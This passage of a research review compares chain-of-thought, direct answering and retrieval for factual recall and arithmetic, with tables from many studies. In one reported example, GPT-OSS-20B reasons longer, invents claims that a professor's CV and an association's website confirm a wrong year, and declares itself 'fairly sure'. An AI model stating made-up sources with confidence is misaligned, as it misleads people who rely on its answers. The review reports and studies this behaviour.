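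The gains that Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 are probably sound, because their direct prompts contained solved examples with answers alone, much like the five-shot prompts that nearly stopped the newer models from reasoning. Hebenstreit and colleagues compared their prompts with the bare question, which left the model free to reason. This may be one reason their prompts seemed to add so little. Meincke and colleagues found that older and smaller models gain most, but that finding also rests on requested answers. When Ariel and colleagues used forced answers on MATH-500, stronger models gained more. A model with 10 points more direct accuracy gained about 10.7 points more from chain-of-thought with forced answers, but only about 0.3 points more with requested answers.

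Leaked reasoning is a poor explanation for the losses in the previous two sections. If the formula holds, leakage multiplies the real gain or loss by a number between 0 and 1, which shrinks it without changing its sign. If some of GPT-4o's direct answers on the hidden-grammar task contained reasoning, the real loss was probably larger than the 23 points that Liu and colleagues measured.

The formula leaves out one exception, a model that reasons only on the questions where reasoning helps. Suppose a set has 50 hard questions, on which accuracy is 20% without reasoning and 80% with it, and 50 easy ones, on which accuracy is 100% without reasoning and 90% with it. Always reasoning gives 85% and never reasoning gives 60%, but reasoning only on the hard questions gives 90%. Chain-of-thought would then gain 25 points over forced answers and lose 5 points to requested ones. Both figures would be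 correct, but the second would matter more to a user who could let the model choose whether to reason. In tests by Ariel and colleagues, models did reason somewhat more on harder questions, but their unprompted reasoning on MATH-500 was still less accurate than chain-of-thought.

### Models that can't be made to answer directly

The newest models make a clean comparison even harder, because users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagships. The same is true of some cheaper or older models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Users can still switch it off in OpenAI's faster GPT-6.1 Terra, in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at all but the two highest effort settings.

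To force an answer, a researcher has to write the beginning of the model's reply, and Anthropic rejects such requests for Claude 4.6 and later models, whether or not reasoning is on. With Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, a researcher can only ask for a direct answer and check whether the model reasons first. The API never returns the raw reasoning, but all of it is billed as output, so the researcher should still be able to tell from the billed length how much the model reasoned.

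As a result, nobody outside these companies can measure what a flagship model gains from reasoning the way researchers did in 2022. Outsiders can still compare less reasoning with more, as some recent benchmarks do. Studies that compare the same weights with reasoning on and off now have to use smaller or older models, and their results may not carry over to flagship models.

### How well could a direct answer do?

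A forced answer shows how well a model does with almost no room to write, which may not be the best it could do without a long chain of thought. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, explored this by changing the model's hidden states just before it answered. Hidden states are lists of numbers that a language model computes at each token and uses to choose the next one.

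In one experiment, researchers had the model reason through a question and saved its hidden state at every token of the reasoning. They then asked the same question with a direct prompt, once for each saved state, replacing the prompt's last hidden state with the saved one. They called the saved states that produced the right answer "recovering" and the others "failed". For each question, they computed a direction by subtracting half the average of the failed states from the average of the recovering states. They then ran the direct prompt again with its last hidden state turned to point in that direction.

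They tested two small models on 25 tasks, including GSM8K and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard:

| Set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 52% | About 1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 69% | 77% | 197 and 245 |
| Direct prompt, turned towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% | 19 and 19 |
| Direct prompt, turned towards the average of the failed states | 9% | 16% | 4 and 6 |
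| Direct prompt, turned towards the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% | 8 and 15 |

The steered models beat chain-of-thought with about a tenth of the tokens. They also did well where reasoning lowered accuracy, such as on a task that involves picking the humorous edit of a name. Given the band name "counting crows", Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose "counting brows" when it answered directly. When it reasoned, it identified the play on words but wrongly chose "mounting crows" as cleverer. On this task, chain-of-thought lowered its accuracy from 71% to 62%, while steering raised it to 93%.

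These results don't give users a way to get better answers, because building the direction requires already knowing the correct ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas built it by sorting hidden states by whether they led to the right answer. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the direction may do little more than point to the right option. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, got all the true-or-false logic expressions right while writing only 3 tokens for each.

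The arithmetic results are harder to explain in this way, because the steered model often wrote out its working. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 9% with the direct prompt, 85% with chain-of-thought and 86% with steering. But when steered, it wrote 39 tokens on average, including short calculations such as "$21 + $50 = $71". Ariel and colleagues would count a reply of that length as long. The GSM8K result is therefore better evidence that a few lines of working can replace a long chain than that the model needs no working at all.

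Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried two methods that don't need the answer to each new question. The first used the average direction for a task. It improved accuracy by more than 10 points only on GSM8K and another arithmetic set, even though they tested it on the same questions they had used to compute it. The second used a program trained to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, and it did no better than the direct prompt.

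## Whether reasoning helps a model recall simple facts

Several studies find that turning on reasoning helps models recall single facts, such as the name of the 10th king of Nepal. This is surprising because, unlike a word problem, a single-hop factual question has no steps to work through. The studies disagree more about the effect of longer reasoning.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

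A model can get a factual question wrong because its weights don't hold the fact, or because they hold it but the model can't recall it. Calderon and colleagues built a test to distinguish these causes. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and collected eight replies per question from 13 models, with and without reasoning.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, researchers gave it the Wikipedia text that comes before the fact. One text says that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money, and stops before naming the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The model had to continue the text or answer a question about it, without reasoning. The researchers counted the fact as stored if the model gave the right name in more than half of its replies to either task.

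The recall test consisted of four questions, asked without the text. Two asked for a band's bassist, and two gave the bassist's name and asked for the band. A model had to answer all four correctly more than half the time.

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Such models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Missing any one of the four questions about a fact counted as a failure, so these figures don't mean that the models would get a quarter or more of ordinary questions wrong.

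Larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall a larger share of them. In Google's Gemma 3 series, the share of facts that a model hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly grew to as much as 40%.

Rare facts show the difference between storage and recall most clearly. Calderon and colleagues used page views to compare facts from the most and least visited Wikipedia pages. These are the results for Gemini-3-Pro:

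| Facts from | Stored | Recalled directly, of those stored | Recalled only with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most visited 20% of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 11.3 points more |
| The least visited 20% of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 20.1 points more |

The model had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones, but it recalled far fewer of them without reasoning. Reasoning closed about 40% of this gap in recall. It also helped more with questions that reverse the order in which Wikipedia presents a fact. GPT-5 gained 19 points on these and 12 on questions in the original order. When models could choose from four options, they answered reversed questions as well as the others, so they seem to store the connection and have trouble only in producing the answer.

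These gains count the facts that a model recalled only with reasoning, but don't subtract those it recalled directly but not with reasoning. Calderon and colleagues say that such losses happen but change their totals only slightly.

### How reasoning brings up a fact

Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for the gains. Reasoning could make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is right by luck. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it could help the model recall a fact it has stored.

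More varied answers would raise the chance that a model is right at least once in eight tries, but they wouldn't make it right nearly every time. The models trained to reason improved on both measures, which rules out variety as the main explanation. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that these models couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they hadn't stored. This gap favours the third explanation, though not decisively, because a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it.

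The Gemma 3 models, which weren't trained to reason, behaved differently. With a chain-of-thought prompt, most of them more often gave a correct answer in at least one attempt but were less consistent. The benefit for recall may therefore depend on training as well as on writing more text, although the two groups of models differ in other ways too.

To find out how reasoning affects factual recall, Gekhman and colleagues switched it on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions, and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which follow templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They collected 100 replies to each question in each mode. Reasoning raised the chance that at least one reply was correct, and the gap between the two modes often widened as the number of replies grew. So reasoning let the models reach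 answers that they would hardly ever have given directly.

About a tenth of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need several steps or some reasoning. Letting the model reason helped no more on these than on the simple ones, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from breaking a question into parts. This evidence is limited because the group is small and the estimates for it are uncertain.

#### Extra computation

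Reasoning can improve recall regardless of its content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original reasoning. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with a direct answer to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. They suggest that because a model computes something at every token, even meaningless tokens give it more computation before answering. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain didn't come merely from being in reasoning mode.

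In one example, the question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. The model answered 2019 when it responded directly, but gave the correct year, 2018, after reasoning. The reasoning only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't run. The model also answered 2018 when filler of the same length replaced the reasoning.

Real reasoning scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same two sets of questions, so filler provided most of the gain for a single reply. Filler fell further short of real reasoning when the model had many attempts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to 2,048 tokens and shrank from 4,096 onwards. Wei and colleagues tried rows of dots in 2022 and found no such gain. Training on long reasoning may have taught newer models to use the extra tokens.

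#### Related facts

The other mechanism, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming, does depend on content. Recalling related facts makes the answer easier to produce, much as recalling the earlier kings of Nepal helped the model name the tenth. The effect held across all the questions. With reasoning switched off, the model did considerably better when given the related facts than when given filler of similar length. It still did better when the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full reasoning with the short list of facts worked just as well.

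### When the recalled facts are false

Stating facts before answering can also lead a model to the wrong answer, because it may make those facts up. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of replies that stated only true facts ended with the right answer, compared with 26.4% of replies that stated at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

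Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would widen these gaps. A gap remains even between replies to the same question, but it doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since a model that has already gone wrong may produce both.

Choosing only from replies that stated facts and got them all right raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Checking the facts took a web search for each one, though, and anyone who can run those searches could look up the answer instead.

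### Getting more from a short piece of reasoning

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, by Ma and Hewitt, measures how much built-in reasoning and a "think step by step" prompt each help models recall facts. Forcing three reasoning models to leave their reasoning empty lowered recall on two sets of trivia and search questions by 6.9 points on average. Adding the prompt to the models' usual reasoning raised recall by only 0.8 points on average.

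Training helped more than the prompt did. The researchers rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on the search questions. Its reasoning grew only slightly, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and often reached the right answer sooner. On SimpleQA, the harder set from which SimpleQA-Verified comes, the score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, as one would expect if a model of this size hasn't stored most of those facts.

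### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

The main evidence against relying on more reasoning comes from Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without access to documents, at several lengths of reasoning. They varied the length through a model's reasoning effort setting or token budget if it had one, and otherwise by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped.

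More reasoning rarely improved accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. On FRAMES, a set of multi-hop questions, GPT-5 gained a few points from low to medium reasoning effort but no more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, however, improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, mainly because the smaller budget often cut them off mid-reasoning.

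Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings on SimpleQA, they rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. The prompt told most of the models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know", but longer reasoning made some models decline less often. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort.

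Two models, Grok-3 mini and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned longer, mostly because they declined more questions. Of the wrong answers that Grok-3 mini no longer gave on SimpleQA, 93% became "I don't know" and only 7% became correct.

A model can become more confident in a guess as it reasons. One question was when John Mylopoulos, a professor in Toronto, became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort, GPT-OSS-20B considered 2011 and 2012, wrote that it was uncertain, and declined to answer. At high effort, it guessed 2005, made up claims that his CV and the association's website listed that year, and repeated them until it wrote that it was "fairly sure". The correct year is 1993.

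How much this matters depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Attempting more questions does little harm when someone just wants the model's best guess, since accuracy stays about the same, but a confident mistake is worse than "I don't know" for someone who will act on the answer without checking it.

### Why computation can't supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why longer reasoning has limits. It concerns facts that can't be worked out from other facts, such as an obscure person's birthday. The argument has four steps:

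1. Before training, every candidate answer is equally likely to be the true one. For a birthday there are 365 candidates.
2. The model can learn about the true answer only through its training, so whatever it knows is in its weights.
3. Without documents or tools, the model produces every reasoning token from the question, the fixed weights and chance. None of these tokens has any other contact with the truth.
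4. The final answer depends only on the question, that text and more chance. It therefore can't carry more information about the truth than the weights do, however long the model reasons.

Step 4 is a case of a general result called the data-processing inequality, which says that processing data can't add information about its source. Another standard result, Fano's inequality, turns it into a limit on accuracy:

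accuracy ≤ (*I* + 1) ÷ log₂ *m*,

where *I* is the information about the answer in the weights, measured in bits, and *m* is the number of candidates. For a birthday, log₂ 365 is about 8.5. If the weights contain nothing about the birthday, *I* is 0 and accuracy can't exceed 1 ÷ 8.5, or 12%. This is a generous ceiling, since guessing would be right once in 365 times. If the weights fully determine the birthday, *I* is 8.5 bits, the formula gives more than 100%, and the limit disappears.

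The argument also explains why wrong answers can rise. The share of questions a model gets wrong is the share it attempts minus the share it gets right. If missing information limits the share it gets right, almost every extra attempt adds an error. In the experiments, longer reasoning made models attempt more questions, but the mathematics doesn't predict this.

The proof is sound, but its relevance depends on how often a model's weights lack the fact. If a model has stored 95–98% of the facts, as Calderon and colleagues found for the strongest models, the limit hardly applies. Those models still miss 11–12% of facts after reasoning, but not because the information is missing from their weights.

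Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have stored, from Wikipedia text that probably appears in most training data. SimpleQA is much harder, and even with reasoning, GPT-5 answered fewer than half of its questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether their models had stored the facts they missed, so their results don't show whether the models lacked those facts or failed to recall them.

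The limit also can't explain by itself why a little reasoning helps and more doesn't, because it applies equally to every reasoning token. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a modest amount of reasoning is enough for the model to recall what it has stored, and that the remaining errors mostly involve facts it lacks. They accept that more computation helps when the information is available, whether in the weights or in documents the model can search.

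### Switching reasoning on and making it longer

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mostly measure different changes. Calderon and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues compare reasoning with none, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compare some reasoning with more. When Zhao and colleagues also tested reasoning against little or none, most models improved on SimpleQA:

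| Model | Correct, little or no reasoning | Correct, with reasoning | Wrong, little or no reasoning | Wrong, with reasoning | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% | 477 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% | 296 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% | 192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% | 534 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% | 618 |
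| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% | 469 |

The model declined the other questions. With reasoning, GPT-5 doubled its correct answers and made fewer mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about 10 points in accuracy, but its wrong answers rose by 19 points because it declined far fewer questions. The two Qwen3 models got almost nothing right either way, which fits the idea that their weights lack most of these facts. Reasoning still helped them decline many questions that they would otherwise have answered wrongly.

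These gains came from a few hundred tokens of reasoning. GPT-5's SimpleQA score, which combines accuracy with a penalty for wrong answers, stayed at about 52% when its reasoning became ten times longer. In the filler experiment, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens. Recall therefore seems to follow the same pattern as mathematics, where accuracy rises with reasoning length and then levels off or falls.

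Longer reasoning doesn't always produce more false answers. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on questions they lack the knowledge to answer, found that reasoning models made up answers more often than other models. But GPT-OSS-20B made up answers less often at medium effort than at low effort. The comparison isn't clean, because the model often ran past the token limit at medium and high effort. Still, it shows that the rise in errors Zhao and colleagues found for the same model doesn't apply to every kind of question.

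### Do familiar questions suffer?

If reasoning helps most with rare facts, it might still hurt on familiar ones, where there is little to recover and a right answer to lose. The best evidence on this comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. They counted how often switching reasoning on corrected a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, as shares of all questions in each set:

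| Question set | Direct accuracy | Corrected | Spoiled | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61.2% | 10.22% | 6.27% | +3.95 |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 47.0% | 9.61% | 7.62% | +1.99 |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 26.9% | 7.10% | 4.42% | +2.68 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 92.4% | 5.00% | 1.11% | +3.89 |

Reasoning helped on balance on all four datasets, but on the factual ones it turned many right answers wrong. Of the answers that were right without reasoning, about one in ten became wrong with it on TriviaQA and about one in six on the search questions, compared with about one in eighty on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a model being able to check each step of a word problem against the information in the problem, while having nothing to check an uncertain fact against.

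In one example, a model correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island when it replied directly. When it reasoned first, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. The reasoning in similar cases often contained remarks such as "But wait" or "I'm getting confused".

Some of these changes would happen anyway, since a model's answers vary between attempts, but chance doesn't seem to explain all of them. While preparing training data, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B each question six times with reasoning and six times without. They selected 5,660 of 76,523 questions, some that the model got right at least five times directly and at most once with reasoning, and others on which reasoning was clearly better.

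On TriviaQA, reasoning corrected 26% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers and made 10% of its right ones wrong. By the formula for the CoT gain, reasoning at those rates would lower accuracy on any set where direct accuracy was above about 72%. That could include sets of familiar questions, though the rates may be different for well-known facts.

Gemini-3-Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored, and reasoning helped it recall most of the rest. Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning nearly always raised the share of questions that models trained to reason answered correctly. That share reflects any questions that reasoning made a model get wrong, but it covers all the study's questions, not just those about popular facts.

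The claim that reasoning hurts on familiar questions is too broad for factual recall. Reasoning does make a model miss some questions it would otherwise have got right, including easy ones like the one about Christmas Island. But none of these studies found a clear overall loss on a set of well-known facts, and the strongest models gained. Reasoning could still hurt on questions that a model already answers almost perfectly, which these averages don't separate out.

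It is also hard to tell in advance which questions a model should answer directly. Wang and colleagues trained a separate small model to decide when Qwen3-8B should reason. Qwen3-8B then averaged 26.6% accuracy on six sets of factual questions, compared with 27.6% when it always reasoned. They got better results by changing the reasoning than by skipping it. They trained Qwen3-8B on groups of replies to the same question, some with reasoning and some without, and rewarded reasoning less when the direct answers did better. Its accuracy rose to 29.6%, and its replies stayed about the same length.

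## What retrieval adds, and how it compares with reasoning and direct answering

Retrieval can supply facts that the model's weights lack, which reasoning alone can't do. It can also cause errors, since a model that would have answered correctly on its own may follow a retrieved passage about the wrong person or thing.

### The original method

The retriever in Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system used vector search to find the passages closest to the question. The generator, a language model called BART with 400 million parameters, read the question with one passage at a time and estimated how likely each possible answer was. The system then combined these estimates, giving more weight to passages that matched the question better.

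A passage's weight is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its inner product with the question. In the earlier example, the inner product was 0.74 for the passage on the kings of Nepal and 0.18 for the one on apple storage. If these were the only two passages, their weights would be 64% and 36%.

Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of combining the estimates. RAG-Sequence assumes that a single passage lies behind the whole answer, while RAG-Token lets each token draw on a different passage:

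RAG-Sequence: *P*(answer) = sum over passages *z* of [*p*(*z*) × *p*(token 1 | *z*) × *p*(token 2 | *z*) × …]

RAG-Token: *P*(answer) = [sum over *z* of *p*(*z*) × *p*(token 1 | *z*)] × [sum over *z* of *p*(*z*) × *p*(token 2 | *z*)] × …

Here *p*(*z*) is the weight of passage *z*, and *p*(token | *z*) is the chance that the generator produces that token given the question, the passage and the answer so far.

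Suppose an answer has two tokens and the system has retrieved two passages of equal weight. One passage makes the first token 90% likely and the second 10% likely, and the other passage does the reverse. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so RAG-Token is better suited to answers that combine several passages. When RAG-Token generated a quiz clue about Hemingway, it drew on one passage for *The Sun Also Rises* and another for *A Farewell to Arms*. On questions with short answers, the two variants did about equally well.

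Lewis and colleagues trained RAG on questions and answers alone, without telling it which passage to use. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, RAG-Sequence gave the exact reference answer 44.5% of the time. T5, a model with 11 billion weights that answers without retrieval, scored 34.5%, or 36.6% with additional training. Even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, RAG was right 11.8% of the time.

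They also showed that replacing the knowledge base updates the system without retraining. They asked the system about 82 leadership positions that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the leaders were from different years, accuracy was 12% or less.

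### When retrieval raises accuracy

Most current systems put all the passages into one prompt, so these formulas no longer describe them. A simpler model covers both designs. Let *g* be the chance that the supplied passages contain the answer, *a*₁ the model's accuracy when they do, and *a*₀ its accuracy when they don't. Then

accuracy with retrieval = *g* × *a*₁ + (1 − *g*) × *a*₀.

For example, if *g* = 0.7, *a*₁ = 0.8 and *a*₀ = 0.2, accuracy with retrieval is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, which is well above a closed-book accuracy of 0.2 but well below one of 0.9.

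The second comparison slightly understates the benefit of retrieval, because *a*₁ and *a*₀ also rise when the model knows the subject. If a model gets 90% of a set of familiar questions right alone, it might get 97% right with a good passage and 80% with a useless one. Accuracy would then be 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.92, slightly better than without retrieval. Retrieval therefore hurts only if some passages make the model less accurate than it would be alone and those losses outweigh the gains from good passages.

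Real values of *g*, *a*₁ and *a*₀ can be worked out from an experiment by Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They asked GPT-3 the questions in PopQA, a set they built of 14,000 short factual questions, with and without the top passage from a Wikipedia search. They reported how often retrieval changed the result and how often the passage contained the answer, which implies the following:

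| | Passage contained the answer | Passage did not |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 42% | 58% |
| Accuracy without retrieval | 51% | 22% |
| Accuracy with retrieval | 84% | 10% |

Good passages added about 14 points to overall accuracy and bad ones took away about 7, so accuracy rose from 34% to 41%. With the other figures unchanged, retrieval would have lowered accuracy if fewer than about a quarter of the passages had contained the answer. The search also succeeded more often on questions GPT-3 could already answer, so *g* rises with familiarity too.

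### Familiar and rare facts

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA to cover rare subjects as well as famous ones, and measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. On the 4,000 least popular questions, larger models scored barely higher than small ones. GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. With retrieved passages, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo beat GPT-3 on these questions. On the most popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval.

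Mallen and colleagues doubted that larger models would ever store many rare facts. Calderon and colleagues later found that the strongest models do store many of them, at least for Wikipedia, but recall some only with reasoning.

Popularity still matters for newer models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested what models know about 600 subjects, grouped by how many entries each has in the database Wikidata. GPT-5.4's recall, the share of the reference facts it produced, rose from 24.2% on the least popular group to 38.7% on the most popular. Its precision, the share of its statements that were correct, stayed between 74% and 79%, so on obscure subjects it mainly left facts out. DeepSeek V3.2 had both lower recall and lower precision on obscure subjects.

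*ADAM* (2025) asked models about people's lives and sorted the people by fame. GPT-4 scored about 65% on the least known people and over 90% on the best known. Retrieval raised most of the commercial models' scores above 95%. It helped the small open model Qwen2.5-7B much more, though obscure people remained harder.

Documents that few people read are a better test of what retrieval adds. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, compared Wikipedia with company filings, American law and patents. GPT-5 wrote questions that needed one to four facts from these documents, GPT-5 Mini answered them, and GPT-5 marked the answers. The figures are averages over nine search methods:

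| Documents | Closed-book | With retrieval | Gain | Search returned all the needed passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 73.7% | 80.8% | +7.1 | 80.9% |
| Company filings | 42.3% | 55.9% | +13.5 | 42.5% |
| American law | 26.1% | 45.8% | +19.7 | 34.8% |
| Patents | 25.0% | 58.4% | +33.4 | 60.6% |

Retrieval helped GPT-5 Mini most in the areas where the model had the least knowledge. The gain on law was large even though the search returned all the necessary information for only about a third of the questions.

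### How passages mislead a model

The averages don't show how poorly GPT-5 Mini handled incomplete passages. Cho and Lee looked separately at the questions that it had answered correctly without retrieval but for which the search missed some of the evidence. With retrieval, it still answered only 9.6% of these questions correctly on Wikipedia and around 50% on the other three collections. It tended to defer to the incomplete passages and decline to answer.

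Passages can also contain a wrong answer that looks right. If someone asks where a minor painter was born and the search returns the biography of a footballer with the same name, the model could mistake the footballer's birthplace for the painter's. In the PopQA experiment, retrieval changed 10% of all answers from right to wrong, and the passage contained the correct answer in only 14% of those cases. It changed 17% from wrong to right, and the passage contained the correct answer in 88% of those cases.

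Small models can answer incorrectly even when given a passage that contains the answer. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, first tested each model without documents to separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Qwen2.5-7B could answer 18.5% of the questions. The models then answered again, with either ordinary search results or a passage guaranteed to contain the answer.

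| Qwen2.5-7B | Questions it knew | Questions it didn't know | Net effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 100% | 0% | |
| Ordinary search | 48.8% | 8.0% | −2.9 points |
| Passage with the answer | 58.4% | 14.6% | +4.2 points |

With ordinary search, the model gained 6.5 points (0.815 × 8.0) on the questions it didn't know and lost 9.5 (0.185 × 51.2) on those it did. When the model failed despite having a good passage, its reply usually had little to do with the passage.

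Pandey offers three possible causes. A longer prompt may draw attention away from the question, the instruction to answer from the passages may override the model's own knowledge, or small models may rely too much on the text that comes first. One test suggests that the instruction is not the main cause. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 12.5% when instructed to use the passages only if they helped, 12.0% with the stricter instruction, and 19.5% with no passages.

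The measured losses on known questions are probably overstated. These questions were chosen because the model had answered them correctly, which it may have done by luck, so a second attempt can only lower the score. Pandey also required the exact wording of the reference answer, and a passage can contain the right words without stating the fact.

The wider conclusion that retrieval does small models more harm than good doesn't hold in general. *Search-R1* (2025) tested the same 7-billion-parameter model with a full copy of Wikipedia, and retrieval raised its accuracy on Natural Questions from 13.4% to 34.9%. Pandey's knowledge base held about 2% of Wikipedia, and the best search method returned a passage containing the answer in its top five results for only 16.3% of questions. With *g* so low, a net loss is unsurprising.

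### The three methods on the same questions

Two studies compared direct answering, chain-of-thought and retrieval on seven sets of factual questions. Both used Qwen2.5 models, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and three passages per search. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model come from *R²-Searcher* (2026) and those for the 7-billion-parameter model from *Search-R1*.

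| Question set | Kind | 3B, direct | 3B, chain-of-thought | 3B, retrieval | 7B, direct | 7B, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Single-hop | 11.8% | 13.7% | 26.0% | 13.4% | 34.9% |
| TriviaQA | Single-hop | 29.4% | 31.2% | 42.4% | 40.8% | 58.5% |
| PopQA | Single-hop | 12.1% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 14.0% | 39.2% |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | 13.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 18.3% | 29.9% |
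| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Multi-hop | 21.1% | 19.4% | 7.9% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop | 1.6% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Bamboogle | Multi-hop | 4.8% | 5.6% | 7.2% | 12.0% | 20.8% |

The table leaves out the 7B model's chain-of-thought scores because they look unreliable. *Search-R1* also tested the 3B model with chain-of-thought and reports 3.2% on TriviaQA, while *R²-Searcher* reports 31.2%. Their direct-answer scores for that model are close (28.8% and 29.4%). Many of the chain-of-thought replies in *Search-R1* were probably in a format that the scoring couldn't match to the correct answers.

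#### Single-hop questions

On single-hop questions, retrieval did far better than chain-of-thought or direct answering. Chain-of-thought added at most 2 points for the 3B model, which probably stores few of these facts in its weights. Larger models can gain more from reasoning, as the previous section showed.

#### Multi-hop questions

A single search helped much less on multi-hop questions, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA it lowered accuracy. According to *R²-Searcher*, this is because plain retrieval can't break a question into several searches. For example, the question "Which king followed the 10th king of Nepal?" names neither man, so a search on its wording may return neither of the two passages needed.

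Cho and Lee measured how much retrieval gets worse as questions require more facts. For company filings, a strong search method returned all the needed passages in its top ten results for 90.1% of questions that needed one fact, but for only 8.5% of those that needed four. The filings repeat information, so the top ten often contained the same fact several times. On Wikipedia, where passages differ more, the figure for four-fact questions was 66.4%.

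Scoring may also exaggerate the losses. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 3B model scored 7.9% with retrieval in *R²-Searcher* and 22.6% in *Search-R1*, although the set-ups were nearly the same. In *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the older model LLaMA2-7B's exact-match score on HotpotQA fell from 15.06% to 8.72% when it was given documents, some of them irrelevant. With only the right documents, the score still fell to 12.07%, but the F1 score, which gives credit for partly matching words, rose from 22.63% to 25.05%. The model was apparently finding more of the answer but wording it less like the reference.

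In the same study, retrieval raised accuracy on PubMedQA from 50.50% to 56.42%. PubMedQA questions ask for a yes, no or maybe answer about a medical finding, and each has a single source document, so the model needs to read only one text.

#### Calculation and science

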